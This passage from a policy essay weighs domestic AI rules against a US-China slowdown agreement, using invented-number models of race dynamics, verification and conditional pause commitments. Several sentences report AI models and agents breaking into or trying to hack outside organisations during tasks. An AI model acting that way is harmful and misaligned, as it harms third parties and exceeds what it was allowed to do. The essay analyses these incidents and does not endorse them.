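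Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese state account, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement after the meeting that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had announced new limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes chips as still a source of friction. The leaders expect to meet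 again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

None of this limits AI development. McGuire thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. An incident channel could still stop an accident from turning into a war, and it would give officials practice in sharing bad news. The Cold War precedent is encouraging, though progress was slow. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972. Even that agreement relied on satellites for verification, with no inspectors on either side's territory.

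### How likely an agreement is to hold

q also depends on whether a signed agreement lasts. One Plan A author estimates a 50 per cent chance that a slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If that risk is constant over time, the chance of failure within five years is about 29 per cent. If the 20 per cent risk from a secret project is independent of the ten-year risk, a signed agreement has about a 40 per cent chance of surviving ten years intact.

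The chance of the two governments signing would then have to be 50 per cent for q to reach the 0.2 of the invented example, and 62 per cent for q to reach the 0.25 that the international attempt needs when m is 0.63. The talks so far don't support either figure. A chance between 10 and 25 per cent over the next few years seems more reasonable, which puts q between 0.04 and 0.10. This range is a judgement, and another incident like the attack on Hugging Face could raise it quickly. It also somewhat undervalues agreements that fail late, since five years of slower development and better safety research would have some value even if the race then resumed.

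### What a failed agreement would cost

The formula uses a single k for every kind of failure, but talks that produce no treaty probably do little harm. They take up officials' time, and they do serious harm mainly if a government puts off its own rules while it waits. A treaty that collapses after some years is more dangerous, partly because of the stockpiled chips. Under Plan A, each country would also have read the other's research, so the American lead would be smaller. Leaders who had used up their political support on one slowdown might not be able to secure another.

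If one state cheats undetected, the state that keeps its promise has in effect slowed down alone, and the first to build a dangerous system may be a secret military project with no outside auditors. A false accusation could also be disastrous. Both designs ultimately allow force, so a government might attack an ordinary data centre that it mistook for a secret project.

The value of attempting an agreement depends on whether every failure adds risk or only the collapse of a signed agreement does. Suppose the chance of signing is 20 per cent and a signed agreement has a 40 per cent chance of holding, so that the chance of success, q, is 0.08 and the chance of a collapse is 0.12. With the earlier invented risks (B = 0.205 and g = 0.08), the possibility of success lowers the expected risk by 0.08 × 0.125 = 0.010. If every failure added 0.01 to the risk, including talks that led nowhere, the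 net reduction would be less than 0.001. If only a collapse adds risk, the attempt is worthwhile as long as a collapse adds less than about 0.083. Below that limit, a lower chance of signing makes the attempt less valuable but not harmful, because it reduces the chances of success and collapse in the same proportion.

Plan A tries to limit the damage from a collapse of the agreement by making the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's army, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement failed, each country would blow up its machines before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on smaller, protected stocks of chips that reflected the balance before the deal. *Five counterintuitive insights* argues that data centres far from the rival would be more likely to survive or to lead to a war.

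The logic is sound if both governments would destroy some of their most valuable property within hours, and if Mongolia and Canada agreed to be hosts. A government that doubted its rival would carry out the destruction might try to capture the machines. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, admits that building more data centres is a good idea only if stronger AI brings large benefits early, verification is reliable and the destruction would work. MIRI's halt needs only reliable verification, but it gives up the help that stronger AI might provide with safety research.

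## How domestic rules affect the chance of an agreement

The formula treats domestic rules and an international slowdown as separate policies, but adopting one can change the prospects of the other. An American law that slowed American companies might convince China that Washington really fears the technology. It might also give China much of what it wanted before negotiations began. Either effect would change q, the probability that states agree on a slowdown and keep to it.

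### Restraint as a sign of sincerity

If the United States asks China for a joint slowdown while American companies work at full speed, Chinese negotiators can ask why Washington hasn't restrained the companies it already controls. They may decide that the Americans aren't really worried and just want China to fall further behind. A US agency with the power to inspect and stop training runs would be one answer. If China then set up a similar agency, the two could work out the terms of an agreement.

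A rule is convincing evidence that a government fears AI only if a government that didn't would be unlikely to adopt it. To use invented numbers, suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington's fear is sincere. A disclosure law is such a small sacrifice that a sincere government might pass one with a probability of 0.9 and an insincere one with a probability of 0.7. Passing it would raise Beijing's estimate only to 36 per cent. If a sincere government would adopt a six-month halt with a probability of 0.6 and an insincere one with a probability of 0.1, a halt would raise the estimate to 72 per cent. The most convincing rules will usually be the ones that put the largest share of a country's AI lead at risk.

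In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, supports pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to "signal seriousness to China", and then trying very hard to negotiate.

American signals so far have been weak and contradictory. The September accord between Trump and the AI companies is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), about a week after he and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI. The companies' signals are mixed too. Karpf (2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) complains that Amodei is very concerned about AI but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. OpenAI, by contrast,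 said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work (Associated Press, *The problem with slowing down AI*). Delaying a listing is costly but doesn't slow research.

American restraint could also help the people in China who want more caution. In September the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. An official who wants to slow Chinese companies can argue for it more easily if American companies are slowing too. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow American rules out of concern for its own safety, which would produce something like an international regime without a treaty. There is little evidence for this yet. Moonshot and other Chinese companies curbed their models' hacking abilities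 in the autumn, but they were responding at least partly to their own government, and no federal law imposed similar limits on American companies.

### Learning to inspect at home

Domestic rules would give people practice in the work an agreement needs. Evaluators inside American companies would learn to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and would learn which records are hardest to fake. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical means of verification together, and that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare for verification. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could set up inspections before it enforces any limit. This practice should raise the chance of an agreement while barely reducing the American lead.

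Domestic regulation could also settle a doubt about Amodei's plan for an international speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. He models the plan on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited long-range missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can see from outside whether a data centre is training an AI's successor or answering customers' questions. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because governments couldn't detect them from a distance. If evaluators with access to a company's own systems can't measure the speed of self-improvement, foreign inspectors have little hope of enforcing a limit on it.

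Only part of this experience would carry over to an agreement. An American company is unlikely to tamper with monitoring equipment in its own data centre, and the government can punish it if it does. A foreign state could tamper with the equipment or with its supply, and no court could stop it. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks government-backed auditors should be enough at home, but an international agreement needs sturdier hardware. It also expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than the United States would have choosing them alone.

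Voluntary inspection provides less practice than inspection required by law. Karpf points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. Mowshowitz writes that AI companies are already giving their evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The companies would presumably give inspectors from China even less access.

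### Whether an early slowdown wastes the lead

Some people who want an international agreement nevertheless oppose an early American pause. They expect careful testing and safety research to matter most in the last months before AI surpasses people at most kinds of work. A country that enters those months eight months ahead of its rivals has time to stop for a while, but one that is two months ahead has almost none. They call this room for delay "slack". An early pause would use up slack while models are less dangerous, and if no agreement followed, the United States would reach the dangerous stage with a smaller lead.

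They compare this with nuclear disarmament. NATO could give up some of its weapons as a gesture of good faith and still deter an attack, but if it destroyed all of them, Russia and China could extort concessions from it. On this view, campaigners should avoid any intermediate goal that makes an agreement only slightly more likely but makes things much worse if there is no agreement. They should ask for an international agreement that regulates companies, rather than an American pause while the United States still has a useful lead.

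Defenders of an early pause reply that China might not use the time to catch up. It might pause too, since it would have less reason to hurry. Its companies might also be forced to slow down, because they depend on American models and research. Or China might get so far ahead that it had more room to slow down than anyone has now. Opponents think China could pause or gain such a lead, but consider both unlikely. They accept that Chinese companies would lose some time, but they expect the gap to close anyway and the slowdown to come mostly in the early period, when it matters less. For a pause of a few months, the evidence on distillation supports this last point, since Chinese companies could keep learning from models that are already public. A commanding Chinese lead would reassure only people who think Chinese developers would use it as carefully as American ones.

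A better reply is that racing ahead could let China steal a very capable model soon after it is built, because, according to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from able to keep out a foreign state's spies. If companies used a pause to improve their security quickly, the United States might have a larger lead when AI becomes most dangerous. The law could require them to make those improvements.

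The slack argument also assumes that a government can use political will, like its lead, only once. *ai pause the case for asap* calls this idea "pausing credit" and questions it. Governments may get better at slowing development by doing it. The AI Futures Project expects an early slowdown to set a precedent and train the officials who would run a later one. It also warns that a government that plans to wait may never act, because it might change its mind or because AI might pass a more dangerous level while people are still arguing about whether it has reached the agreed one. The slack argument is therefore stronger against a long early halt than against a short one, which uses less of the lead and gives officials much of the same practice.

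### Rules that end when a rival catches up

A government that slows down alone may not keep it up. PauseAI (2024) said that single countries, especially the United States, "can and should" pause immediately. But it said that nobody can expect a country to risk its competitive advantage with a long pause unless others do the same.

American politicians used fear of China to argue against AI rules before the country had any strict ones. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) describes how, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the Trump administration presented regulation as a way to lose an arms race. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned in September 2026 that rushed regulation could give China an advantage, though he also wanted to meet industry leaders to agree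 on safeguards. If such arguments work when the American lead is about eight months, they will be harder to resist when it is two months.

Congress could plan for this by writing the conditions for speeding up into the law. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, regulators could tighten the limit on risk if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China accelerated. This would protect the American lead and give China a reason to show restraint. But the promise to speed up would also make the rule less convincing as evidence that the United States fears AI more than losing, because it would still race as soon as the contest got close. Chinese companies would also have a reason to hide their progress, since the United States would go slowly as long as they seemed far behind.

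An unplanned repeal would do more damage, because if Congress dropped its own rules under pressure, Beijing would have good reason to expect it to drop a treaty the same way.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that companies in both countries move to new generations of frontier models less often, with each side free to speed up if the other breaks the agreement. The public can easily check whether releases follow a schedule based on dates, but it is harder to check internal use, which can begin weeks before a company announces a model.

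### What is left to bargain with

A government that has already slowed its companies can't offer to slow them in exchange for something. The previous section's example, in which a leader and a follower bargain over a total value of 1, shows the disadvantage. The leader wanted at least 0.76 and the follower at least 0.33, which add up to 1.09, so no deal could satisfy both.

Suppose the leader now adopts a long halt, and both governments believe this moves 15 percentage points of the chance of winning from the leader to the follower. The leader would then accept 0.62 and the follower would want 0.47, so together they still want 1.09. The halt doesn't change the chance of a deal, but it shifts the terms in the follower's favour.

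The result changes if the halt also persuades the follower that AI is dangerous. The leader has the most advanced systems, so its fear is some evidence that they are dangerous. If the follower raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 20 per cent, it would settle for 0.24 even with its better chance of winning. The two sides would then settle for a total of 0.86, so a deal is possible. In this example, persuading the follower helps the chance of a deal much more than the leader's loss of bargaining position hurts it.

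If a halt had an end date, the United States would still have something to trade, because it could offer to extend the halt. Under Lifland's similar plan, American companies would resume if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

### Which step comes first

People who want both policies disagree about the order. David Krueger and The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) propose starting with the companies, while Lifland proposes starting with an American pause. Amodei says his three steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

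| Proposal | First | Next | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger | Company leaders agree to a conditional pause | The United States and China agree | The rest of the world joins |
| The Korea Times | Companies make voluntary pledges | Pledges become binding rules | An international body enforces them |
| Amodei | Each company admits outside evaluators | Companies in democracies agree on standards and limits | Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments |
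| Lifland | American developers pause | The United States seeks an international slowdown | If talks fail, developers resume slowly |

Krueger's order best protects the lead if each company pauses only when its rivals do, because no company stops until the others have agreed. For the same reason, it sends a weaker signal than a pause that has already begun. It also needs early help from governments. Amodei writes that some of the coordination he wants between companies is legally difficult, and The New Indian Express reports that he wants a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

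Amodei's first step gives up almost none of the lead, and Anthropic has begun it. Support for his second step is uncertain. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that within days of the September essay, European governments said halting AI was not an option. This suggests that other democracies may not accept strict limits, though it doesn't rule out the milder pacing Amodei proposes.

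For the third step, Amodei lists four possible agreements with China, from easiest to hardest. The Associated Press describes the first three: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing of models before release; and a speed limit on self-improvement. The New Indian Express reports the fourth, a full pause. Domestic rules could directly prepare for testing and the speed limit, since a government that already tests its own companies' models can describe exactly what it wants the other side to do.

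Lifland's main objection to Amodei is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, so domestic rules can't be a substitute for an agreement. If he is right, much of the rules' value is their effect on q. The AI Futures Project has not settled on which should come first. In Plan A, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but *How to pace the US frontier* says that starting at home may be better.

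### Chip controls and the charge of containment

Amodei wants to slow American companies while making it harder for Chinese ones to catch up. His third step in the November essay is to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Diario TI reports that he also wants to limit China's remote access to data centres, and Mowshowitz lists three chip bills that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These measures address the objection that rivals will take the lead, but they may make China less willing to sign an agreement.

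The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of measures to contain China. It objected to the ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security against model theft. It interprets Amodei as wanting to cut China off first, widen the gap, and only then offer to negotiate a slowdown.

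Chinese officials were more restrained. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its governance. The Commerce Ministry dismissed the American accusations about distillation and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The officials objected more to the measures against China and the way Amodei talks about China than to the idea of a slowdown, so it is unclear whether China would accept one if the United States dropped the measures.

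Some of the damage may come from Amodei's language. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, wrote in a letter to The Straits Times that a government is unlikely to negotiate after being labelled a "grave danger". In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he accepts that the case for export controls may be sound, but would emphasise what both countries stand to lose. He cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more opposed to working with them. The study did not cover the leaders who would decide whether to cooperate.

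The New Indian Express makes a stronger argument about the controls themselves. It uses a race model like that of Roussel and colleagues and says Amodei is describing the case in which the leader pauses and the follower races. In that model, the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips doesn't make it more afraid. Roussel's figures also show that the larger the leader's advantage, the more both sides must fear a catastrophe before both will pause, because the follower has more to gain from racing while the leader pauses.

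But this gain disappears if inspectors would catch the follower at once, and a larger lead can then make a deal easier. In the bargaining example before the halt, suppose chip controls convince the follower that its chance of winning is 20 per cent instead of 40. It would then settle for 0.14. The leader would need at least 0.76, so a deal is possible, but the follower could get at most 0.24. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China won't agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual agreement. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* is more optimistic about a small gap. The Soviet Union was slightly behind in the means of delivering nuclear weapons when the SALT talks began, and it preferred a freeze to a race it might lose badly.

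Chip controls are most likely to lower q if they are permanent, because China then has nothing to gain by agreeing. They could raise q if Washington offered to relax them step by step in return for verified limits. Relaxing them would reduce the United States' lead, which is a reason to do it only once inspections work. Protection against theft is different, because an agreement would need it anyway. Chip controls have not stopped the two governments from talking, though talking is much easier than signing a treaty.

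### How far q has to rise

Suppose a government will seek an agreement in any case and is deciding whether to adopt domestic rules first. Let q′ be the chance that the attempt succeeds if it does, and G the direct gain from the rules. If the attempt succeeds, the risk is g with or without the earlier rules. If it fails, the rules still apply and the risk is B − G + k. Adopting the rules first therefore lowers the expected risk by:

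(q′ − q)·(B − g + k) + (1 − q′)·G

With the invented risks and a p of 0.84, the value used earlier for delays, B is 0.208 and B − g + k is 0.138. If the direct gain is zero, only the first term remains, so any rise in q makes the rules worth adopting under the formula. A rise from 0.20 to 0.25 would lower the risk by about 0.007. Harms outside the formula, such as delays to new medicines, could outweigh a reduction that small.

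Few rules would have a direct gain of exactly zero. The table applies the same calculation to the halts considered earlier, with q starting at 0.20.

| Domestic rule | Direct effect on risk | q′ at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt, Chinese companies lose three months | 0.031 lower | Worth adopting even if q′ is 0 |
| Six-month halt, Chinese companies lose no time | 0.018 lower | 0.08 |
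| Rule with no direct gain | None | 0.20 |
| Year-long halt, Chinese companies lose no time | 0.011 higher | 0.26 |

The answer for a rule with no direct gain is different if the government could also do nothing. At a q of 0.04, the bottom of the range estimated for the next few years, seeking an agreement does slightly more harm than good if every failed attempt adds 0.01 to the risk. The rule would have to raise q to just over 0.07 for the rule and the attempt to reach an agreement together to be better than doing nothing. If failed talks do no harm, this threshold disappears.

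A low q also limits the harm a domestic rule can do by making an agreement less likely. If q is 0.08, losing all chance of an agreement would raise the risk by about 0.011, which is less than the six-month halt directly lowers it in either case. Someone who thinks an agreement is unlikely therefore has little reason to reject a useful domestic rule for fear of weakening America's position in the talks.

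The year-long halt is much harder to justify as a first step. It would have to raise q from 0.08 to about 0.15, for example by raising the chance of signing from 20 to 30 per cent and the chance that a signed agreement holds from 40 to 50 per cent.

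## Choosing a policy while the leader is uncertain

A government has to choose between domestic rules and an attempt at an international slowdown before anyone knows who will build the first dangerous system. To choose, it only needs to know whether p, the chance that its rules would bind that developer, is above or below the point at which the two policies are equally good.

### Break-even values

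With the invented numbers from the formula, the international attempt beats domestic rules when q, the chance that states agree on a slowdown and keep to it, is larger than:

(0.05p + 0.005) / (0.18 − 0.05p)

The numerator is the gain from domestic rules plus the 0.01 lost if an attempt fails. The denominator is the improvement that success would bring plus the same 0.01. The threshold is about 0.37 if p is 0.9, 0.19 if p is 0.5 and 0.12 if p is 0.3.

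The estimate of q for the next few years was 0.04 to 0.10, which is below all three. Even at 0.10, domestic rules are better unless p is under about 0.24. For the United States, p is probably above 0.8 if dangerous systems arrive within two years, so doubt about its exact value shouldn't change the American choice. That doubt matters more to a government whose companies are well behind or that expects dangerous systems much later.

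All this assumes mild rules, with a d of 0.05. Stricter rules could shrink the lead enough to do net harm. The table shows how large d can be before that happens, if the rules still reduce the domestic risk from 0.20 to 0.15.

| Extra risk from a foreign developer (f − h1) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
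| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

A six-month American halt probably has a d between 0.1 and 0.2. It is clearly worthwhile in the second row, doubtful in the third and harmful in the fourth. A two-month delay, with a d of 0.03 to 0.07, is worthwhile for the United States in every row. So people who agree about the American lead can still disagree about the halt. A supporter may think a foreign developer would be slightly more dangerous than an American one, while an opponent thinks it would be several times as dangerous.

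### When an average is good enough

Both gains are linear in p, which means that each changes by a constant amount for every 0.1 increase in p. If p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, the government can therefore use the average, 0.6. At 0.6, domestic rules gain 0.025, halfway between their gains at 0.9 and 0.3, and the international attempt gains 0.020.

This shortcut fails if the other quantities change with p, as they probably do. A delay costs a country more of its chance of being first in a close race than in a lopsided one. The bell-curve model used earlier shows how much this can matter. Take a six-month halt, a typical error of eight months and Chinese companies that lose no time:

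| Situation | d | Gain from the halt |
|---|---|---|
| p is 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| p is 0.3 | 0.20 | −0.005 |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| p is 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.001 |

The halt's true expected gain is ten times what someone would get by calculating d from the average p of 0.6. That shortcut makes the halt look almost worthless because it treats the situation as a close race, when one side has a clear advantage and nobody knows which. In this model, the shortcut always overstates the chance of being first that a country gives up.

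A close race may also change q, but the direction is unclear. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could secretly catch up during a joint pause in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That suggests an agreement between near equals will be harder to sustain, although the game by Roussel and colleagues suggests it will be easier to reach.

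The effect on the average gain is small. If q is 0.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.3, the international attempt gains 0.0185 on average instead of 0.020. But the same change can make it pointless to find out who leads.

### The value of learning who leads

Suppose a government could learn whether p is 0.9 or 0.3 before choosing a policy, perhaps from spies who had seen what a rival's unreleased models can do. The value of that information is how much better the government does, on average, by choosing after it learns p than by choosing now.

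If the government chooses now, it adopts domestic rules and gains 0.025. If it learns the value of p first, it adopts domestic rules when p is 0.9 and gains 0.040, or seeks an agreement when p is 0.3 and gains 0.023. The average gain is 0.0315, so the information is worth 0.0065, which is a further reduction of about two thirds of a percentage point in the risk of catastrophe.

That is a weak reason to wait. If waiting reduces what either policy would achieve by more than about a fifth, the government does better to choose at once. Intelligence is also unreliable. A source that is right four times out of five would be worth about 0.003, less than half as much as a perfect one.

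The information has value only if it could change the decision, and that depends heavily on q:

| q if p is 0.9 | q if p is 0.3 | Gain if choosing now | Gain if choosing after learning p | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.0315 | 0.0065 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.0398 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |

The value of q in the last row is closest to the estimate for the next few years. An agreement is then so unlikely that mild domestic rules are better at either value of p, so learning which value is true would not change the choice. With q at 0.08, that information is still worth about 0.004 to a government considering the six-month halt, because the halt helps if p is 0.9 and does harm if p is 0.3.

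These sums assume that learning who leads doesn't change how anyone races. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examine that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). Their model adds luck to the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, so a state slightly ahead wins more often than its rival but not always. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they find they are close.

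In the model, openness reduces the risk overall unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that even a small lead almost guarantees victory. If AI can build its own successors, a lead of a few weeks might be enough. The harm from publishing an accurate comparison of the two countries' best unreleased models could then exceed its benefit to a careful government, which is 0.0065. But not knowing a rival's progress can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that fear of a German atomic bomb pushed the United States to develop its own quickly, and that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

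### Measures that help whoever is first

Some measures reduce the lead so little that a government can adopt them without knowing who is ahead. Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* recommends several that barely slow American companies, including safety features in hardware and reporting of large training runs. It also recommends security standards because they slow foreign developers.

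**Protecting model weights.** If an American company is first, good security keeps a dangerous system away from thieves. If a Chinese company is on course to be first, security at least denies it American models that could speed up its research. Gan calculates that if the follower absorbed the leader's work half as fast, the leader could pause for about 15 months instead of 12 without being overtaken. The risk of catastrophe after its longest pause would fall from 29 to 18 per cent, assuming that the first arrival ends the danger. Better security would achieve only part of that, because theft is only one way followers learn from the leader.

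Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry protect models that can automate AI research at roughly the fourth of five security levels set by the research organisation RAND, which would make theft unlikely even by well-resourced attackers. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone, but UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has begun training sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

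Staff may be the weak point in a company's security. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a foreign state, from the threats its security standard had to withstand, arguing that the models of that period did not justify the effort. Requiring this protection only once models do justify it may be too late, because a company can't quickly rebuild its computer systems and vet its employees. Security against theft also doesn't stop a model already running inside the company from doing harm.

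Developers in both countries use similar training methods, so a company that reports a failure can warn all the others. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its own models had broken into three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists both incidents, as well as the hacking of three companies by Google's Gemini in May. Google disclosed the Gemini incident only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

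A legal duty to report would have obliged Google to speak, but it can't make a company notice what its models have done. Anthropic found its three cases only by going back through old records. Sometimes nobody can be sure whose agents were involved. The research laboratory Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website and said their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Foreign developers can learn from the reports only if the regulator publishes enough detail, and some of that detail may also help attackers.

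A trusted computer can check roughly where a nearby chip is by sending it a signed question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Smugglers can delay the reply, but they can't make a chip seem closer than it is. These checks would help enforce export controls, which support the American lead, and would provide part of the list of chips that an international agreement needs. Inspectors under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could also use the checks to find chips in countries that had not joined.

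A location check can't reveal what a chip is computing. It also misses older chips and Chinese chips that lack the feature. A state might extract the secret key from one chip and use it to answer for another. China may see the checks as another part of the effort to contain it, unless they also apply to American chips in American data centres.

Research on verification can raise q by producing better ways to check an agreement. With the invented numbers, each percentage point of q is worth about 0.0014 if p is 0.9 and 0.0017 if p is 0.3. If the government does seek an agreement, raising q by four or five percentage points would therefore be worth about as much as learning who leads.

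Gan shows why the cost of monitoring matters. In Gan's model, two countries pause for 36 months but keep acquiring chips, so a secret project catches up faster the later it starts. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. The countries have to pay for more and more monitoring to catch a cheat in time, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. With Gan's illustrative costs, that happens in month 19. If research halved the cost of monitoring, the agreement could last until about month 32, when too little of the pause would be left for a secret project to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. The dates depend on invented values, but the time available to respond to cheating is likely to shrink in any pause that lets both sides keep building data centres.

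This research would fail if the equipment it produced worked in a laboratory but neither army would allow it into its data centres. The main loss would then be money, unless politicians had used the research as an excuse to delay domestic rules.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment lets a country promise to slow down without the risk of being the only one that does. Suppose Congress passed a six-month halt that would start only if China adopted the same halt and inspectors could confirm it. The United States would keep its lead, so d would be about zero. At a p of 0.84, the commitment would gain 0.042 if China joined and nothing if it refused.

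An unconditional halt gains 0.018 if Chinese companies lose no time and 0.031 if they lose half as much time as American ones. So the conditional version is better only if the chance that China matches the halt is above 43 per cent in the first case or 74 per cent in the second. These thresholds are somewhat too high because they leave out safety improvements in China. Even so, a condition that protects the lead can easily lose more than it gains. It is most useful for long halts, which would do harm if a country adopted them alone.

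The best-known promise of this kind is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. The company writes that having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development would be good for the world. It expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did too and there were systems to verify that they had. It says that a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that somebody must decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

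The statement leaves all of those decisions open. It describes what Anthropic expects to do but doesn't promise it, and it depends on systems that don't exist. If one company near the frontier refused, the condition would not be met and everyone else could carry on. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control. The statement did commit the company to help build the missing systems, so outsiders can judge it partly by whether that work gets done.

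Conditional promises also work only in some races. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AI that can replace people in most economic and military work. Suppose being first is worth 1 more than being second, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. Its expected gain from accelerating is then 0.2. If either country accelerates, both also suffer an expected loss from the added danger.

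If that cost is 0.1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither should believe the other's promise to hold back. If the cost is 0.3, they are in a trust dilemma. A promise to hold back if the other does is then credible, and they mainly need a way to check that both are keeping it. Without one, each may keep racing while it waits for the other to hold back.

When the countries choose repeatedly, a threat can restrain them even if the cost is low. Each holds back until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good. If racing brings no other benefit along the way, the model of Abraham and colleagues implies that the threat works as long as the cost is larger than 0.2 times the chance that the technology arrives in the current round. With a cost of 0.1, it works until that chance reaches 50 per cent. Near the end of the race, when governments are most likely to need a promise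 to hold back, the threat stops working because a country that cheats and gets the technology first can no longer be punished.

Anthropic's formal policy has a different gap. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 version committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It will now delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor near that level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

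Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the most dangerous case. The first will rarely apply while OpenAI is only weeks away. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, and its six-week delay in November shows that it sometimes acts without being obliged to. But Anthropic wrote these commitments itself and can change them. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the earlier policy had been presented as unconditional and that the change was "massive".

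A company may also benefit from promising more than its rivals do. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a model in which competitors respond to one company's credible commitment to go slower by slowing down themselves. All of them can end up better off, because a catastrophe caused by any company would hurt them all. In that model, a company that waits for its rivals to move first gives up the chance to influence them. The result depends on rivals believing the commitment, and they have little reason to believe a policy that the company can revise within months.

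### Promises that depend on danger

A promise can also take effect when AI passes a danger threshold, whatever rivals are doing. In principle, this saves the lead for when a delay is most useful, but it is difficult to recognise the threshold in time.

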